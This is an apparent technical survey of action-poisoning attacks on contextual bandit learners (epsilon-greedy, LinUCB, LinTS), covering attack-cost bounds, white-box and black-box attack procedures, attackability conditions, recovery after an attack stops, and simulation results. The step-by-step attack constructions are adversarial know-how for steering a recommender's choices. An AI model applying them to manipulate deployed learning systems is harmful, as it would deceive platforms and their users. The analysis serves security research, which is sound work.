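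Mean rewards have to be positive because multiplying a negative number by a factor between 0 and 1 makes it larger. For example, 0.8 times −0.5 is −0.4, so the non-target arms would look better than the target. Liu and Lai suggest that the attacker add a constant $c$ to all rewards in its own calculations. A non-target arm's recorded mean then becomes $(1-\alpha)\mu_{\text{target}}-\alpha c$. This is linear in the context only if the contexts contain a constant feature or something equivalent, as they do in Liu and Lai's synthetic data, where the first entry of every context is 1.

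### Any learner with sublinear regret

Proposition 1 in the 2023 paper applies to any learner whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, however the learner explores. With at least the same probability, the white-box attack makes the learner pull the target in all but a sublinear number of rounds, at a sublinear attack cost.

The proof takes a few lines. Under attack, the learner is in effect facing a bandit problem in which the target is the best arm in every context. Let $\gamma$ be the target's lowest mean reward over all contexts. In that apparent problem, each non-target pull adds at least $\alpha\gamma$ to the regret, so

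$$\text{number of non-target pulls}\;\le\;\frac{\text{regret in the apparent problem}}{\alpha\gamma}.$$

If the regret is sublinear, the number of non-target pulls and the attack cost are too. In the example, $\alpha\gamma$ is 0.12, so a learner with an apparent regret of 1,000 after a million rounds has chosen non-target arms at most 8,333 times. By the same inequality, a good learner rarely pulls the target when there is no attack, because the target is then the inferior arm.

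The proof applies the learner's regret guarantee to the apparent problem, so the guarantee has to hold there too. The apparent problem differs from the real one in two ways that could affect the guarantee.

In the example, the gap between the best and second-best arms falls from 0.3 to 0.12. Auer and colleagues tune epsilon-greedy with a lower bound $g$ on this gap. If the designer has chosen $g=0.3$, it is no longer a lower bound, and the logarithmic guarantee no longer applies. The attack still works. With $c=6$, the random rounds give each arm about $67\ln t$ pulls by round $t$, so the chance of mistaking another arm for the target falls roughly like $t^{-0.48}$. Non-target pulls then grow at most roughly like $\sqrt T$, much slower than $T$.

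The other is the noise. The learner records rewards whose mean jumps at random between 0.6 and 0.2, and these jumps alone have a standard deviation of 0.18. This is harmless for clicks, because the recorded rewards are still zeros and ones, and a learner that assumes $R=½$ allows for any such mixture. But if a learner is tuned to rewards with a standard deviation of 0.1, the level in Liu and Lai's simulations, the jumps add more noise than its guarantee allows for, and Proposition 1 as stated does not cover this case.

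### The logarithmic bound for LinUCB

For LinUCB, Liu and Lai account for the mixing noise explicitly. Their Lemma 1 says that, with high probability, the learner's estimate for every non-target arm $i$ satisfies

$$\big|\langle x_t,\hat\theta_i\rangle-(1-\alpha)\langle x_t,\theta_{\text{target}}\rangle\big|\;\le\;(\beta_i+\rho)\,w_i(x_t),\qquad \rho=LS\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\tfrac{2KT}{\delta}} .$$

Without $\rho$, this would be LinUCB's usual margin around a false value. The extra term accounts for the mixing. Mean rewards are at most $LS$, so the size of a jump is also at most $LS$.

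The derivation of $\rho$ has a gap. Liu and Lai apply Azuma's inequality, which bounds a sum of random terms when each has mean zero given everything that happened before it. Their terms are the jumps, each multiplied by a weight $x_t^\top V_i^{-1}x_k$. But $V_i$ also contains contexts from after round $k$, and which later rounds enter it depends on the learner's choices, which in turn depend on the earlier jumps. The inequality requires the weights to be fixed in advance, and these are not. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found that the original analysis of LinUCB neglected the same kind of dependence.

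Their theorem also supplies the repair. The jump and the ordinary noise can be treated as a single noise term of size $\sqrt{R^2+L^2S^2/4}$, because a jump stays within an interval of length $LS$. The estimate then satisfies

$$\big|\langle x_t,\hat\theta_i\rangle-(1-\alpha)\langle x_t,\theta_{\text{target}}\rangle\big|\le\Big(\sqrt\lambda S+\sqrt{R^2+\tfrac{L^2S^2}{4}}\sqrt{2\log\tfrac K\delta+d\log\big(1+\tfrac{L^2N_i}{\lambda d}\big)}\Big)w_i(x_t).$$

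The constants change, but the growth with $T$ does not.

The rest of the proof is the argument that limited LinUCB's pulls of a poor arm, now applied to all the arms the attacker dislikes. Suppose LinUCB chooses a non-target arm $i$. The target's record is honest, so its score is at least its true mean. Arm $i$'s score must be at least as high, which gives

$$\langle x_t,\theta_{\text{target}}\rangle\;\le\;(1-\alpha)\langle x_t,\theta_{\text{target}}\rangle+(2\beta_i+\rho)\,w_i(x_t),$$

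and therefore $\alpha\gamma\le(2\beta_i+\rho)\,w_i(x_t)$. The limit on squared widths, added up over the $K-1$ non-target arms, then gives Theorem 1:

$$\text{attack cost}\;\le\;\frac{2d(K-1)}{(\alpha\gamma)^2}\,(2\beta+\rho)^2\,\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{\lambda d}\Big),$$

where $\beta$ is the margin factor after $T$ pulls. Since $\beta^2$ and $\rho^2$ grow like $\log T$, the cost is of order $\log^2T$.

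The proof relies on the learner's own margin only for the target, whose record the attacker has not altered. LinUCB's margins for the other arms are too narrow for the noise in their records, but this does not affect the proof. If the noise makes one of those arms look too bad, the learner avoids it, which helps the attacker. If it makes the arm look too good, $\rho$ or its repaired version covers the extra pulls. Theorem 1 therefore applies to LinUCB even when the mixing noise invalidates the learner's regret guarantee.

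The factor $1/(\alpha\gamma)^2$ makes the bound larger when the target is only slightly better than the worst arm. In a single context, at the largest permissible $\alpha$, the product $\alpha\mu_{\text{target}}$ is half the gap between the means of these two arms. If the target's mean were 0.25 instead of 0.6, the product would fall from 0.2 to 0.025, and the factor would be 64 times as large.

### An attacker that has to estimate the rewards

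The black-box attacker knows a permissible value of $\alpha$ and estimates the reward vectors by ridge regression, as the learner does. When the learner chooses a non-target arm, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. For every non-target arm, it subtracts a margin from its own estimate of the reward in context $x_t$. The arm with the lowest result becomes the candidate for the worst arm.
2. It computes $q_t$ from its estimates for the target and the candidate. If the result falls outside the range from ½ to $1-\alpha$, it uses the nearer end of the range.
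3. It executes the target with probability $q_t$ and the candidate otherwise.
4. It updates its estimates for both arms, whichever of them it executed.

The last step uses importance weighting. If an arm had probability $p$ of being executed, its entry is the reward divided by $p$ when the attacker executes it and 0 otherwise, so the entries average to the arm's mean reward. With $q_t=0.7$ and no noise, the target's entry is $0.6/0.7=0.857$ in 70% of attacked rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.6. The worst arm's entry is $0.2/0.3=0.667$ in the other 30% and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.2.

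The attacker needs this weighting because the better the attack works, the fewer non-target choices there are to learn from. If the attacker used only the rounds in which it executed an arm, it might have little evidence about that arm for some kinds of visitor. With weighting, both arms gain an observation for every context in which they could have been executed. Weighting also adds noise, since the weights can reach 2 for the target and $1/\alpha$ for a candidate. The limits on $q_t$ matter because if one of the probabilities could approach zero, a single entry could dominate the estimate.

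The attacker's early errors can make a non-target arm look better than the target. For example, if the attacker mistakes the best arm for the worst and mixes with $q_t=0.7$, the learner records an average of $0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.9=0.69$ for the non-target arm. The proof shows that the recorded mean can differ from $(1-\alpha)\mu_{\text{target}}$ only by an amount proportional to the attacker's own confidence widths, and that the sum of the squared widths is bounded, as it is for the learner.

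The learner's estimates may then stray further from their false values than under the white-box attack, by a factor of up to

$$1+\frac{4d}{\alpha}\sqrt{K\log\Big(1+\frac{tL^2}{\lambda d}\Big)} .$$

Squaring this in the final count gives Theorem 2, an attack cost of order $\log^3T$ against LinUCB. The single additional logarithm sounds cheap, but the bound also gains a factor of order $d^2K/\alpha^2$, which matters far more than $\log T$ at ordinary horizons. (Liu and Lai use Azuma's inequality for the attacker's estimates too, and the same repair works there.)

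Theorem 2 covers only LinUCB, because its proof follows LinUCB's scores round by round. For the learners in question, the proofs cover the following:

| Learner | White-box attack cost | Black-box attack cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UCB, no contexts | order $\log T$ | order $\log T$ |
| LinUCB | order $\log^2T$, Theorem 1 | order $\log^3T$, Theorem 2 |
| LinTS | sublinear, Proposition 1 | no bound |
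| Epsilon-greedy, decaying $\varepsilon_t$ with sublinear regret | sublinear, Proposition 1 | no bound |
| Epsilon-greedy, constant $\varepsilon$ | no sublinear bound | no bound |

Proposition 1 and known regret guarantees together bound the attack cost for some of these learners. LinTS has regret of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, so the attack cost has at most that order. For epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon_t=t^{-1/3}$ and sufficiently varied contexts, the bound is about $T^{2/3}$. These bounds come from a general argument, and the true attack costs may be much lower.

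Proposition 1 does not apply to epsilon-greedy with a constant epsilon, because that learner's regret is linear. With three arms and $\varepsilon=0.1$, random exploration alone picks non-target arms in 6.7% of rounds. An attacker who responds to all of them intervenes in a number of rounds that grows linearly with the horizon, even if the learner pulls the target in the other 93%.

Liu and Lai also extend the attack to generalized linear models, in which the expected reward is a fixed function of the inner product. They analyse how many actions the attacker changes against UCB-GLM, the upper-confidence-bound learner for these models.

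### When the target is the worst arm

All these constructions need an arm that is worse than the target. In the 2020 paper, Liu and Lai show that if the target is the worst arm, no attack that swaps only order $\log T$ actions can keep UCB's non-target pulls down to order $\log T$. Whichever arm the attacker executes, the rewards recorded for non-target arms average at least as much as the target's true mean. The swaps can raise the target's average only by about $\log T$ divided by its number of pulls, which becomes negligible as the pulls accumulate.

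By the theorem, the number of non-target pulls is at least of order $T^a$ for any $a$ below $9/(64K)$. With three arms, $a$ is less than 0.047, so $T^a$ is still below 2 after a million rounds. Ignoring constants, $T^{0.047}$ doesn't overtake $\log T$ until about $10^{42}$ rounds. The theorem therefore separates the two cases asymptotically but gives little information about how hard the attack is at realistic horizons.

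Appendix A of the 2023 paper makes a related argument for LinUCB. Suppose the target is the worst arm in every context during the first $T_K$ rounds, and $T_K$ is a fixed share of $T$. If the attacker leaves pulls of the target alone, the other arms never look worse than it does, and the learner keeps choosing them. The attacker could instead swap some of the target's own pulls for a better arm. But Liu and Lai show that $C$ such swaps shift the learner's estimate of the target's reward, on average over those rounds, by at most about

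$$2dLS\,\log\Big(1+\frac{L^2T_K}{\lambda d}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C}{T_K}} .$$

Raising the estimate by a fixed amount requires $C$ to be proportional to $T_K$, up to logarithmic factors. The paper therefore concludes that no efficient attack exists for such sequences of contexts.

That conclusion is too strong, because the attacker can use a smaller lead as $T$ grows. Suppose the attacker in the three-arm example wants the learner to choose the arm worth 0.2. It redirects every choice of the other two arms to that arm, which alone would make all three average 0.2. It also replaces 7% of the learner's pulls of the wanted arm with pulls of the arm worth 0.9, which raises the wanted arm's recorded average to $0.93\times0.2+0.07\times0.9=0.249$. With click rewards and the LinUCB settings used earlier ($R=½$, $\lambda=S=L=1$, $\delta=0.1$), the condition $\Delta\le2\beta w$ allows each of the other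 arms at most about 15,300 pulls in a million rounds. LinUCB therefore chooses the worst arm in about 97% of rounds, and the attacker changes about 100,000 actions in total.

A tenth of all rounds is a lot to poison. But if the 7% falls like $T^{-1/3}$ as the horizon grows, both the swaps on the wanted arm and the pulls of the other arms stay near order $T^{2/3}$, which is sublinear. So an attacker can force the worst arm on LinUCB, at least with a single context, though this attack poisons more than logarithmically many rounds.

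In practice, a target arm is more likely to be worst for only some visitors than for all of them. Liu and Lai sketch a white-box attack for this case. It teaches the learner a different false vector for the non-target arms, which makes them look worse than the target except near the contexts where the target is worst. The learner would keep choosing other arms only in and around those contexts. Liu and Lai have not proved a bound for this attack. Their simulations suggest that the number of actions the existing attack changes grows in proportion to the share of contexts where the target is worst.

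### Arms that share one vector

Each attack above gives every non-target arm a false record without changing the target's, which is possible because each arm has its own vector. Wang, Xu and Wang (2022), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, studied reward poisoning where all arms share a single unknown vector $\theta$ and each arm $a$ has a fixed feature vector $x_a$. They found that in this setting an attack cannot succeed for some target arms.

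Their example has three arms with features $(0,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(-1,2)$. The true $\theta$ is $(1,1)$, so the expected rewards are 1, 3 and 1. Suppose the attacker wants the learner to pull the arm $(0,1)$. If the attack succeeds, the learner pulls this arm in nearly every round and sees its true reward in nearly all of them, which fixes the second entry of its estimate near 1. Write the estimate as $(a,1)$. The other arms' estimated rewards are then $2+a$ and $2-a$. These add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, and the target's estimated reward of 1 can't be the highest. Without the arm $(-1,2)$, the attacker could steer the learner's estimate to $(-2,1)$, under which the arm $(1,2)$ is worth 0 and the target is still worth 1.

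A problem is attackable if every learner with sublinear regret can be made to pull the target almost always at a sublinear attack cost. To test for this, Wang and colleagues look for a false vector, within a length limit, that leaves the target's reward unchanged and gives the target the largest lead over the best other arm. The problem is attackable if and only if that lead is positive. In the example, the largest lead is −1, at $a=0$, so the problem is not attackable. To prove a problem unattackable, it is enough to find one learner with sublinear regret that can't be attacked at sublinear cost, and plain LinUCB is such a learner.

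Reward poisoning can promote any target, even the worst arm, if the feature vectors are at right angles to one another, as they are for arms without contexts. Garcelon and colleagues found that in contextual bandits with a separate vector for each arm, altered rewards can also force any target on any learner with sublinear regret. A reward attacker doesn't need an arm worse than the target because it can record any value as the reward.

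Sharing a vector also increases the total change an attack must make to the rewards when the attacker doesn't know $\theta$. The attack by Wang and colleagues first makes the target look best for about $\sqrt T$ rounds to collect rewards from it. It then runs the test on its estimates and, if the lead is positive, lowers the other arms' rewards accordingly. Against LinUCB, the total change is of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors.

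Liu and Lai leave action attacks with a shared vector to future work, but the reward result gives a partial answer for fixed feature vectors. If no reward attack with a sublinear total change in reward can make LinUCB settle on a target, no action attack with a sublinear number of swaps can either. This is because a reward attacker who knows the arms can imitate any swap by replacing the chosen arm's reward with a draw from the executed arm's distribution. Each replacement changes the reward by a bounded amount on average, so a sublinear number of swaps corresponds to a sublinear total change in reward. In the example with features $(0,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(-1,2)$, neither kind of attack can therefore make LinUCB settle on the arm $(0,1)$ within these limits.

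A problem that is attackable through rewards may be harder, or impossible, to attack through actions. A swap can only record rewards that some real arm would have produced, while the false vector found by the test of Wang and colleagues may require rewards below the worst arm's. The test cannot be used to determine whether an attack through actions is impossible or only harder.

Later work extends both kinds of attack to reinforcement learning, where an action also affects the situation that comes next. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) fully characterizes when linear Markov decision processes, a multi-step relative of the shared-vector bandit, can be attacked, but again only for poisoned rewards. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers swapped actions when there are infinitely many to choose from. A learner is unlikely to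 settle on one exact action there, so the attacker accepts any action within a set distance of its target.

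## Why exploration does not correct the false feedback

Exploration makes up for a lack of data, but it cannot correct data recorded under the wrong arm, because the attacker can also redirect the exploratory pulls.

When rewards are clicks, no amount of exploration can expose the attack. In the three-arm example, the attacker's mix of the target and the worst arm produces a click with probability 0.6 in 70% of attacked rounds and 0.2 in the rest, which is equivalent to a click with probability 0.48 in all of them. The learner therefore gets the same kind of data as it would on an honest platform where both non-target arms earn 0.48. A learner that does well on the honest platform pulls the target in nearly every round, and it does the same under attack because it cannot distinguish the two platforms from their data.

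Rewards on a finer scale can contain evidence of the false feedback. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.03, the rewards recorded for the best arm would cluster around 0.6 and 0.2, with few near their average of 0.48. None of the three learners would detect this, because they keep only the matrix $V_i$ and the vector $b_i$, which do not show how widely the individual rewards are spread.

### Certainty about a false value

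Each pull of arm $i$ increases $V_i$ by the same amount, whichever arm the attacker executes. The following table shows LinUCB's updates for the best arm, with the earlier settings for clicks ($R=½$, $\lambda=S=L=1$, $\delta=0.1$) and every reward equal to its mean.

| Pulls of the best arm | Estimate, honest rewards | Estimate under attack | LinUCB's margin in both cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
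| 10 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.13 |

LinUCB's confidence interval still includes the true mean of 0.9 after ten false rewards, but not from the 36th onward. By the 500th, the interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.60, and more data would only tighten it around 0.48.

LinTS uses the same matrix to set the spread of its random scores. With $v=0.5$, after a hundred false rewards it draws the best arm's score with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the true mean is more than eight standard deviations above the centre. Epsilon-greedy does not measure uncertainty. The convergence that Li and colleagues describe still happens under attack, but the best arm's estimate converges to 0.48.

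### Exploration as a cost to the attacker

Exploration does make the attack more work, because the attacker cannot prevent every exploratory pull. Jun and colleagues show this for epsilon-greedy with poisoned rewards. Their attacker makes the learner choose the target in every greedy round but cannot influence its choice in the random ones. The number of rewards the attacker must falsify therefore depends on the learner's exploration schedule.

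With constant epsilon, random pulls of non-target arms take up $\varepsilon(K-1)/K$ of all rounds, or 6.7% for three arms and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The attacker changes the action in slightly fewer rounds, 5.7%, because it sometimes leaves a choice of the worst arm unchanged. With a single context, it could change even fewer by leaving the worst arm's record alone and redirecting only some pulls of the best arm to the worst. To keep the best arm's average below 0.6, it has to redirect at least three in seven of that arm's pulls, or 1.4% of all rounds. Even this smaller number of changes grows in proportion to $T$.

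Wider margins have a similar effect on LinUCB. Under attack, it pulls the best arm until $0.48+\beta/\sqrt n$ drops to the target's score, which takes roughly $(\beta/0.12)^2$ false rewards. With the click settings, this is about 510 for each non-target arm in a million rounds. Doubling $\beta$ roughly quadruples this number, but the total for both arms would still be only about 0.4% of rounds, and the best arm's estimate would still settle at 0.48. Doubling $\beta$ also roughly quadruples the pulls wasted on poor arms when nobody is attacking.

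The normal tail probabilities imply that LinTS receives about 275 false rewards per non-target arm in a million rounds at $v=0.5$, and about 17,000 at $v=6$, which is roughly the value that Agrawal and Goyal need for their guarantee. At $v=6$, the attacker has to falsify the reward in about 3.5% of rounds, and LinTS chooses the target in the rest.

An attacker who can directly alter rewards benefits when a learner stops exploring an arm. In the simplest case in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020), the attacker knows the horizon and makes the first reward of each non-target arm so low that UCB's margin cannot make up the difference before the run ends. UCB then never tries those arms again, and the total change in reward is of order $\sqrt{\log T}$. Epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon_t=cK/t$ would still try them again, and Zuo proves that attacking it requires a total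 change of at least order $\log T$. An attacker who swaps actions cannot make a reward that low, because every reward it can produce comes from a real arm.

### When the attack stops: epsilon-greedy

Suppose the attacker leaves after the learner has recorded $n$ false rewards for the best arm. The figures in the rest of this section are calculated from the update rules, not measured in experiments. They assume the three-arm example with one context, an apparent reward of 0.48, and a target whose long, honest record averages 0.6. Except where stated, they ignore noise in the rewards and the small effect of $\lambda$.

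To the learner, the end of the attack looks like a jump in the best arm's mean from 0.48 to 0.9, so research on bandits with changing rewards applies. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) uses the term "belief inertia" for the way old observations delay a learner's response to such a change.

Epsilon-greedy returns to the best arm when the arm's average passes 0.6. After $m$ honest rewards this requires

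$$\frac{0.48\,n+0.9\,m}{n+m}>0.6,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m>0.4\,n .$$

Until then, every greedy choice goes to the target, and the honest rewards come only from random pulls. The waiting time therefore depends on the schedule. For an attack that lasts a million rounds, counting only random pulls:

| Schedule | False rewards, best arm | Honest rewards needed | Further rounds until recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
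| $\varepsilon_t=0.1$ | 33,333 | 13,333 | 400,000 |
| $\varepsilon_t=t^{-1/3}$ | 5,000 | 2,000 | 660,000 |
| $\varepsilon_t=1/\sqrt t$ | 667 | 267 | 960,000 |
| $\varepsilon_t=\min(1,200/t)$ | 634 | 254 | 44 million |

With constant epsilon, recovery takes 40% as long as the attack did, whatever the value of epsilon. A larger epsilon brings in honest rewards faster after the attack, but it also brought in false ones faster during it. The last schedule has the fewest false rewards to outweigh but takes by far the longest to recover, because it makes so few random pulls by the time the attack ends.

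Mendelson and Tadmor compare the numbers of old and new samples in the same way to prove a lower bound on regret. In their example, one arm always pays ½, and a second arm pays 0 until about halfway through the run and 1 after that. The second arm's average stays below ½ until it has as many new observations as old ones. With probability at least one half, random exploration doesn't collect enough new observations until the run is nearly over. They conclude that for every constant epsilon, there is a problem with a single change in which the regret is at least $T/8$.

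A late attack is also harder, because the learner's earlier honest rewards still count toward its averages. If the best arm already has $h$ honest rewards, the attacker needs $2.5h$ false rewards averaging 0.48 to pull the arm's average below 0.6. Redirecting every pull to the worst arm reduces this to $0.75h$. After 100,000 honest pulls of the best arm, the attacker must still redirect 75,000 pulls before a greedy learner switches arms.

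### When the attack stops: LinUCB

LinUCB makes no random pulls. It returns to the best arm only if that arm's score exceeds the target's, which falls towards 0.6 as the target's own margin shrinks. The best arm's margin depends only on how often the learner has pulled that arm, so it stays fixed while the learner pulls the target. If

$$0.48+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}<0.6,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n>\Big(\frac{\beta}{0.12}\Big)^2,$$

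LinUCB never returns. The threshold is about 550 with the click settings. With the parameters from Liu and Lai's 2023 simulations, $\beta$ is about 2.6 and the threshold is about 470, if one context repeats.

During the attack, though, LinUCB approaches this threshold from below. It pulls the best arm only when that arm's score is the highest, so that score never falls far below the target's. After a million attacked rounds, the best arm has about 510 false rewards, and its score and the target's are nearly equal, at about 0.603. If the attack ends then, the target's margin keeps shrinking, and the best arm has the higher score again within about 70,000 rounds. An uncorrupted reward then raises the best arm's estimate by about $0.42/n$ but narrows its margin by only $0.06/n$, so its score rises and LinUCB keeps pulling it.

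Without noise, the attack would have to last about a billion rounds to push the mixed record past the threshold. When the rewards are clicks, a single reward can move the score about ten times as far, so one or two unlucky clicks could push it past the threshold after about ten million rounds.

Harsher swaps can make the learner permanently stop pulling the best arm much sooner. Suppose $\beta$ is fixed at 1, as in the earlier LinUCB example, and the attacker always redirects to the worst arm. LinUCB pulls the best arm for the fifth time after about 19,000 rounds. That pull lowers the arm's score from 0.607 to 0.575, which is below the lowest value the target's score can reach. After these five swaps of the best arm, the attacker can stop intervening and LinUCB will keep pulling the target.

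### A margin that grows with time

With the margin $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/n}$ from Liu and Lai's 2020 paper, where $t$ is the round and $n$ is the number of times the arm has been pulled, UCB always returns to the best arm eventually. If that arm's recorded average is 0.48 and the noise is $\sigma=0.1$, UCB pulls it again once $\log t$ exceeds about $0.16\,n$. During the attack, $n$ grows only like $\log t$ and reaches about 85 after a million rounds, so the next pull comes at most about 170,000 rounds later. If the attacker has always redirected to the worst arm, the best arm has only eight false rewards after a million rounds, but the margin has to make up a gap of 0.4, so the ninth pull comes around round 1.6 million.

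But a learner that eventually returns to an arm can do so too late to benefit. Mendelson and Tadmor construct a problem in which every arm gives zero reward at first, so UCB pulls them all equally often and its margins shrink. Then one arm starts to give a reward of 1 and the others a small reward $\Delta$. If UCB tries one of the $\Delta$ arms first, that arm's score rises above the rest and UCB keeps pulling it until the end of the run. For $T>32K\ln T$, the expected regret is more than $0.3(1-1/K)T$. The bound holds both for a margin based on the fixed horizon and for one that grows with $\log t$.

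Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, trace this slowness to UCB's limited exploration, which makes it efficient when rewards don't change. They show that for any learner, there is a problem with changing rewards on which its regret is at least a constant times $T$ divided by its regret on the unchanging problem. UCB's regret is of order $\log T$ without changes, so on some such problem it is at least of order $T/\log T$.

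In their simulation, the direction of the change matters too. Three arms have success rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and the third arm's rate rises to 0.9 at round 3,000 and falls back to 0.4 at round 5,000. UCB-1 switches to the third arm very quickly after the rise, because its margin for that arm is still wide, but takes a very long time to return to the first arm after the drop. The rise resembles the end of an attack, since the learner has pulled the improved arm relatively rarely. At the start of a late attack, the learner's favourite arm has a long good record, as the third arm does before the drop.

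### When the attack stops: LinTS

LinTS pulls the best arm again when its random score exceeds the target's. The target's own score hardly varies after so many pulls, so the chance is about $\Phi(-0.12\sqrt n/v)$. For $v=0.5$:

| False rewards of the best arm | Chance of pulling it in the next round |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | 1 in 9 |
| 100 | 1 in 120 |
| 275 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 400 | 1 in 1.3 million |
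| 625 | 1 in 1 billion |

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) uses the same kind of tail bound for Thompson sampling without contexts. The attacker alters stored rewards before the learner updates on them in a batch. The learner may still choose a non-target arm in the next round, but the attacker can make the probability of this arbitrarily small.

LinTS never rules out the best arm, and it collects false rewards so slowly that only very long attacks reach the lower rows of the table. After a million attacked rounds it has collected about 275 false rewards, so the first honest pull takes 29,000 rounds on average. That pull raises the arm's estimate and makes the next one about 20% more likely. The best arm's average passes the target's after 110 honest pulls, which take about 190,000 rounds, with more than half of those rounds needed for the first five pulls.

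In the version that Agrawal and Goyal analyse for an unknown horizon, $v$ grows with the square root of $\ln t$. An arm's random scores therefore spread out slowly while it goes unchosen, and the learner returns to it a little sooner.

### Varied contexts

With more than one context, how quickly a learner recovers depends on the contexts as well as the number of false rewards. A pull in context $x$ adds $xx^\top$ to $V_i$, so contexts with small entries get little weight. Suppose there is one feature, the attacker recorded all $n$ false rewards at $x=1$, and every visitor after the attack has $x=0.5$. Each honest reward then counts a quarter as much as one at $x=1$, and epsilon-greedy needs $1.6n$ of them instead of $0.4n$.

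New kinds of visitor can bring LinUCB or LinTS back to the best arm, because the margin is wide for features the learner has not seen. But this may correct the estimate only for those visitors. Suppose the false rewards all came from context $(1,0)$, and visitors with context $(1,1)$ arrive after the attack. The second feature has no effect on rewards, so the best arm earns 0.9 from them too. LinUCB tries the arm, which earns far more than predicted. Least squares can fit both sets of rewards almost perfectly by leaving the first coefficient at 0.48 and setting the second to 0.42. The learner now recommends the best arm to the new visitors, wrongly crediting the second feature, and still predicts 0.48 for the old ones. More visitors of the new kind would not change that. To correct the first coefficient, the learner needs honest rewards from visitors without the second feature, and it will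 not collect any if it has passed the threshold for them.

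## Simulations of the three learners with and without attack

The recovery times above are calculations, but Liu and Lai measured how the learners behave during an attack. They ran epsilon-greedy, LinUCB and LinTS for a million rounds each, first without an attack and then under the white-box and black-box attacks, and counted how often each learner pulled the target. The table of results in their 2023 paper had already appeared in *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2021).

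### Three sets of contexts

Every experiment has ten arms and contexts with six entries. Liu and Lai took the contexts from three sources:

- **Synthetic data.** The first entry of every context and every arm's vector is 1. The other five are random numbers between −0.447 and 0.447.
- **Jester**, a collection of 4.1 million ratings of jokes from 1999 to 2003. Liu and Lai used ten jokes and 38,432 users who had rated them all.
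- **MovieLens 25M**, with 25 million ratings of films. Here they used ten films and 7,344 users.

For the joke and film datasets, a fitted model gives each user and each item a vector of six numbers, and the inner product of the two vectors approximates the user's rating of the item. In each round, the simulation draws a user at random and uses that user's vector as the context. The reward is the inner product of the context and the executed arm's vector, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The learners therefore never receive a real rating, and apart from the noise, rewards are exactly linear in the context in all three datasets. Real ratings deviate from any fitted model, and the simulations cannot show how those deviations would affect the learners or the attack.

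Liu and Lai set $\alpha=0.2$, $\lambda=2$ and $\delta=0.1$, and averaged each result over ten runs. They do not report how much the runs varied, so small differences in the table below may be due to chance.

All of these results come from one research group, and it is unclear whether anyone else has rerun the experiments. Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Sequential Decision Making Algorithms* (2024), covers the same attack but is not an independent check. Garcelon and colleagues also attack LinUCB and LinTS, but through rewards and contexts. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) poisons the contexts of learners based on neural networks. Replicating the main table would take at most 45 hours on a single processor core, since it needs 270 runs and Liu and Lai put each at no more than ten minutes.

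### How often each learner pulled the target

The table gives the average number of rounds, out of a million, in which the learner chose the target.

| Learner | Attack | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epsilon-greedy | None | 2,124.6 | 5,908.7 | 3,273.5 |
| | White-box | 982,122.5 | 971,650.9 | 980,065.6 |
| | Black-box | 973,378.5 | 939,090.2 | 935,293.8 |
| LinUCB | None | 8,680.9 | 16,927.2 | 13,303.4 |
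| | White-box | 981,018.7 | 911,676.9 | 969,118.6 |
| | Black-box | 916,140.8 | 875,284.7 | 887,373.1 |
| LinTS | None | 5,046.9 | 18,038.0 | 9,759.0 |
| | White-box | 981,112.8 | 908,488.3 | 956,821.1 |
| | Black-box | 918,403.8 | 862,556.8 | 825,034.8 |

On the synthetic data, all three learners pulled the target in less than 1% of rounds without an attack and in about 98% under the white-box attack. Under the black-box attack, epsilon-greedy pulled it in 97.3% of rounds, LinUCB in 91.6% and LinTS in 91.8%. The lowest share under attack in the table is 82.5%, for LinTS on MovieLens with a black-box attacker.

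Without an attack, the learners pull the target very rarely, partly because of how it was chosen. With ten randomly drawn arms, each is the best in a tenth of contexts on average, so a good learner would pull an arbitrary arm about 100,000 times. But Liu and Lai's analysis requires a target that is never the worst arm. In the synthetic data, reversing the signs of a context's last five entries gives an equally likely context in which the ranking of the arms is reversed, so a target that is never the worst is also never the best.

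Subtracting the attacked counts from a million gives the number of non-target choices:

| Learner | Attack | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epsilon-greedy | White-box | 17,878 | 28,349 | 19,934 |
| | Black-box | 26,622 | 60,910 | 64,706 |
| LinUCB | White-box | 18,981 | 88,323 | 30,881 |
| | Black-box | 83,859 | 124,715 | 112,627 |
| LinTS | White-box | 18,887 | 91,512 | 43,179 |
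| | Black-box | 81,596 | 137,443 | 174,965 |

The attack cost cannot exceed these numbers, and it is a little lower because the attacker sometimes executes the arm the learner chose. Liu and Lai also plot the cumulative attack cost over the million rounds and describe all 18 curves as sublinear. There is no proved bound for LinTS or epsilon-greedy under the black-box attack, so these simulations are the main evidence that the attack works on them.

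### Differences between the learners

On all three datasets, epsilon-greedy pulled the target arm least often of the three learners without an attack and most often with one. It has no confidence margin, so its greedy step stops choosing a non-target arm as soon as that arm's estimate falls below the target's. LinUCB and LinTS keep trying the arm for longer.

LinUCB's margin is wide in these experiments. With the published settings, the factor $\beta$ is about 2.7 for an arm with several thousand pulls. The term $\sqrt\lambda S$, which allows for the effect of regularisation on the estimate, contributes 2 of this, and the noise contributes only about 0.7. A smaller $\lambda$ would make LinUCB explore less and probably lower both its clean count and the attack cost.

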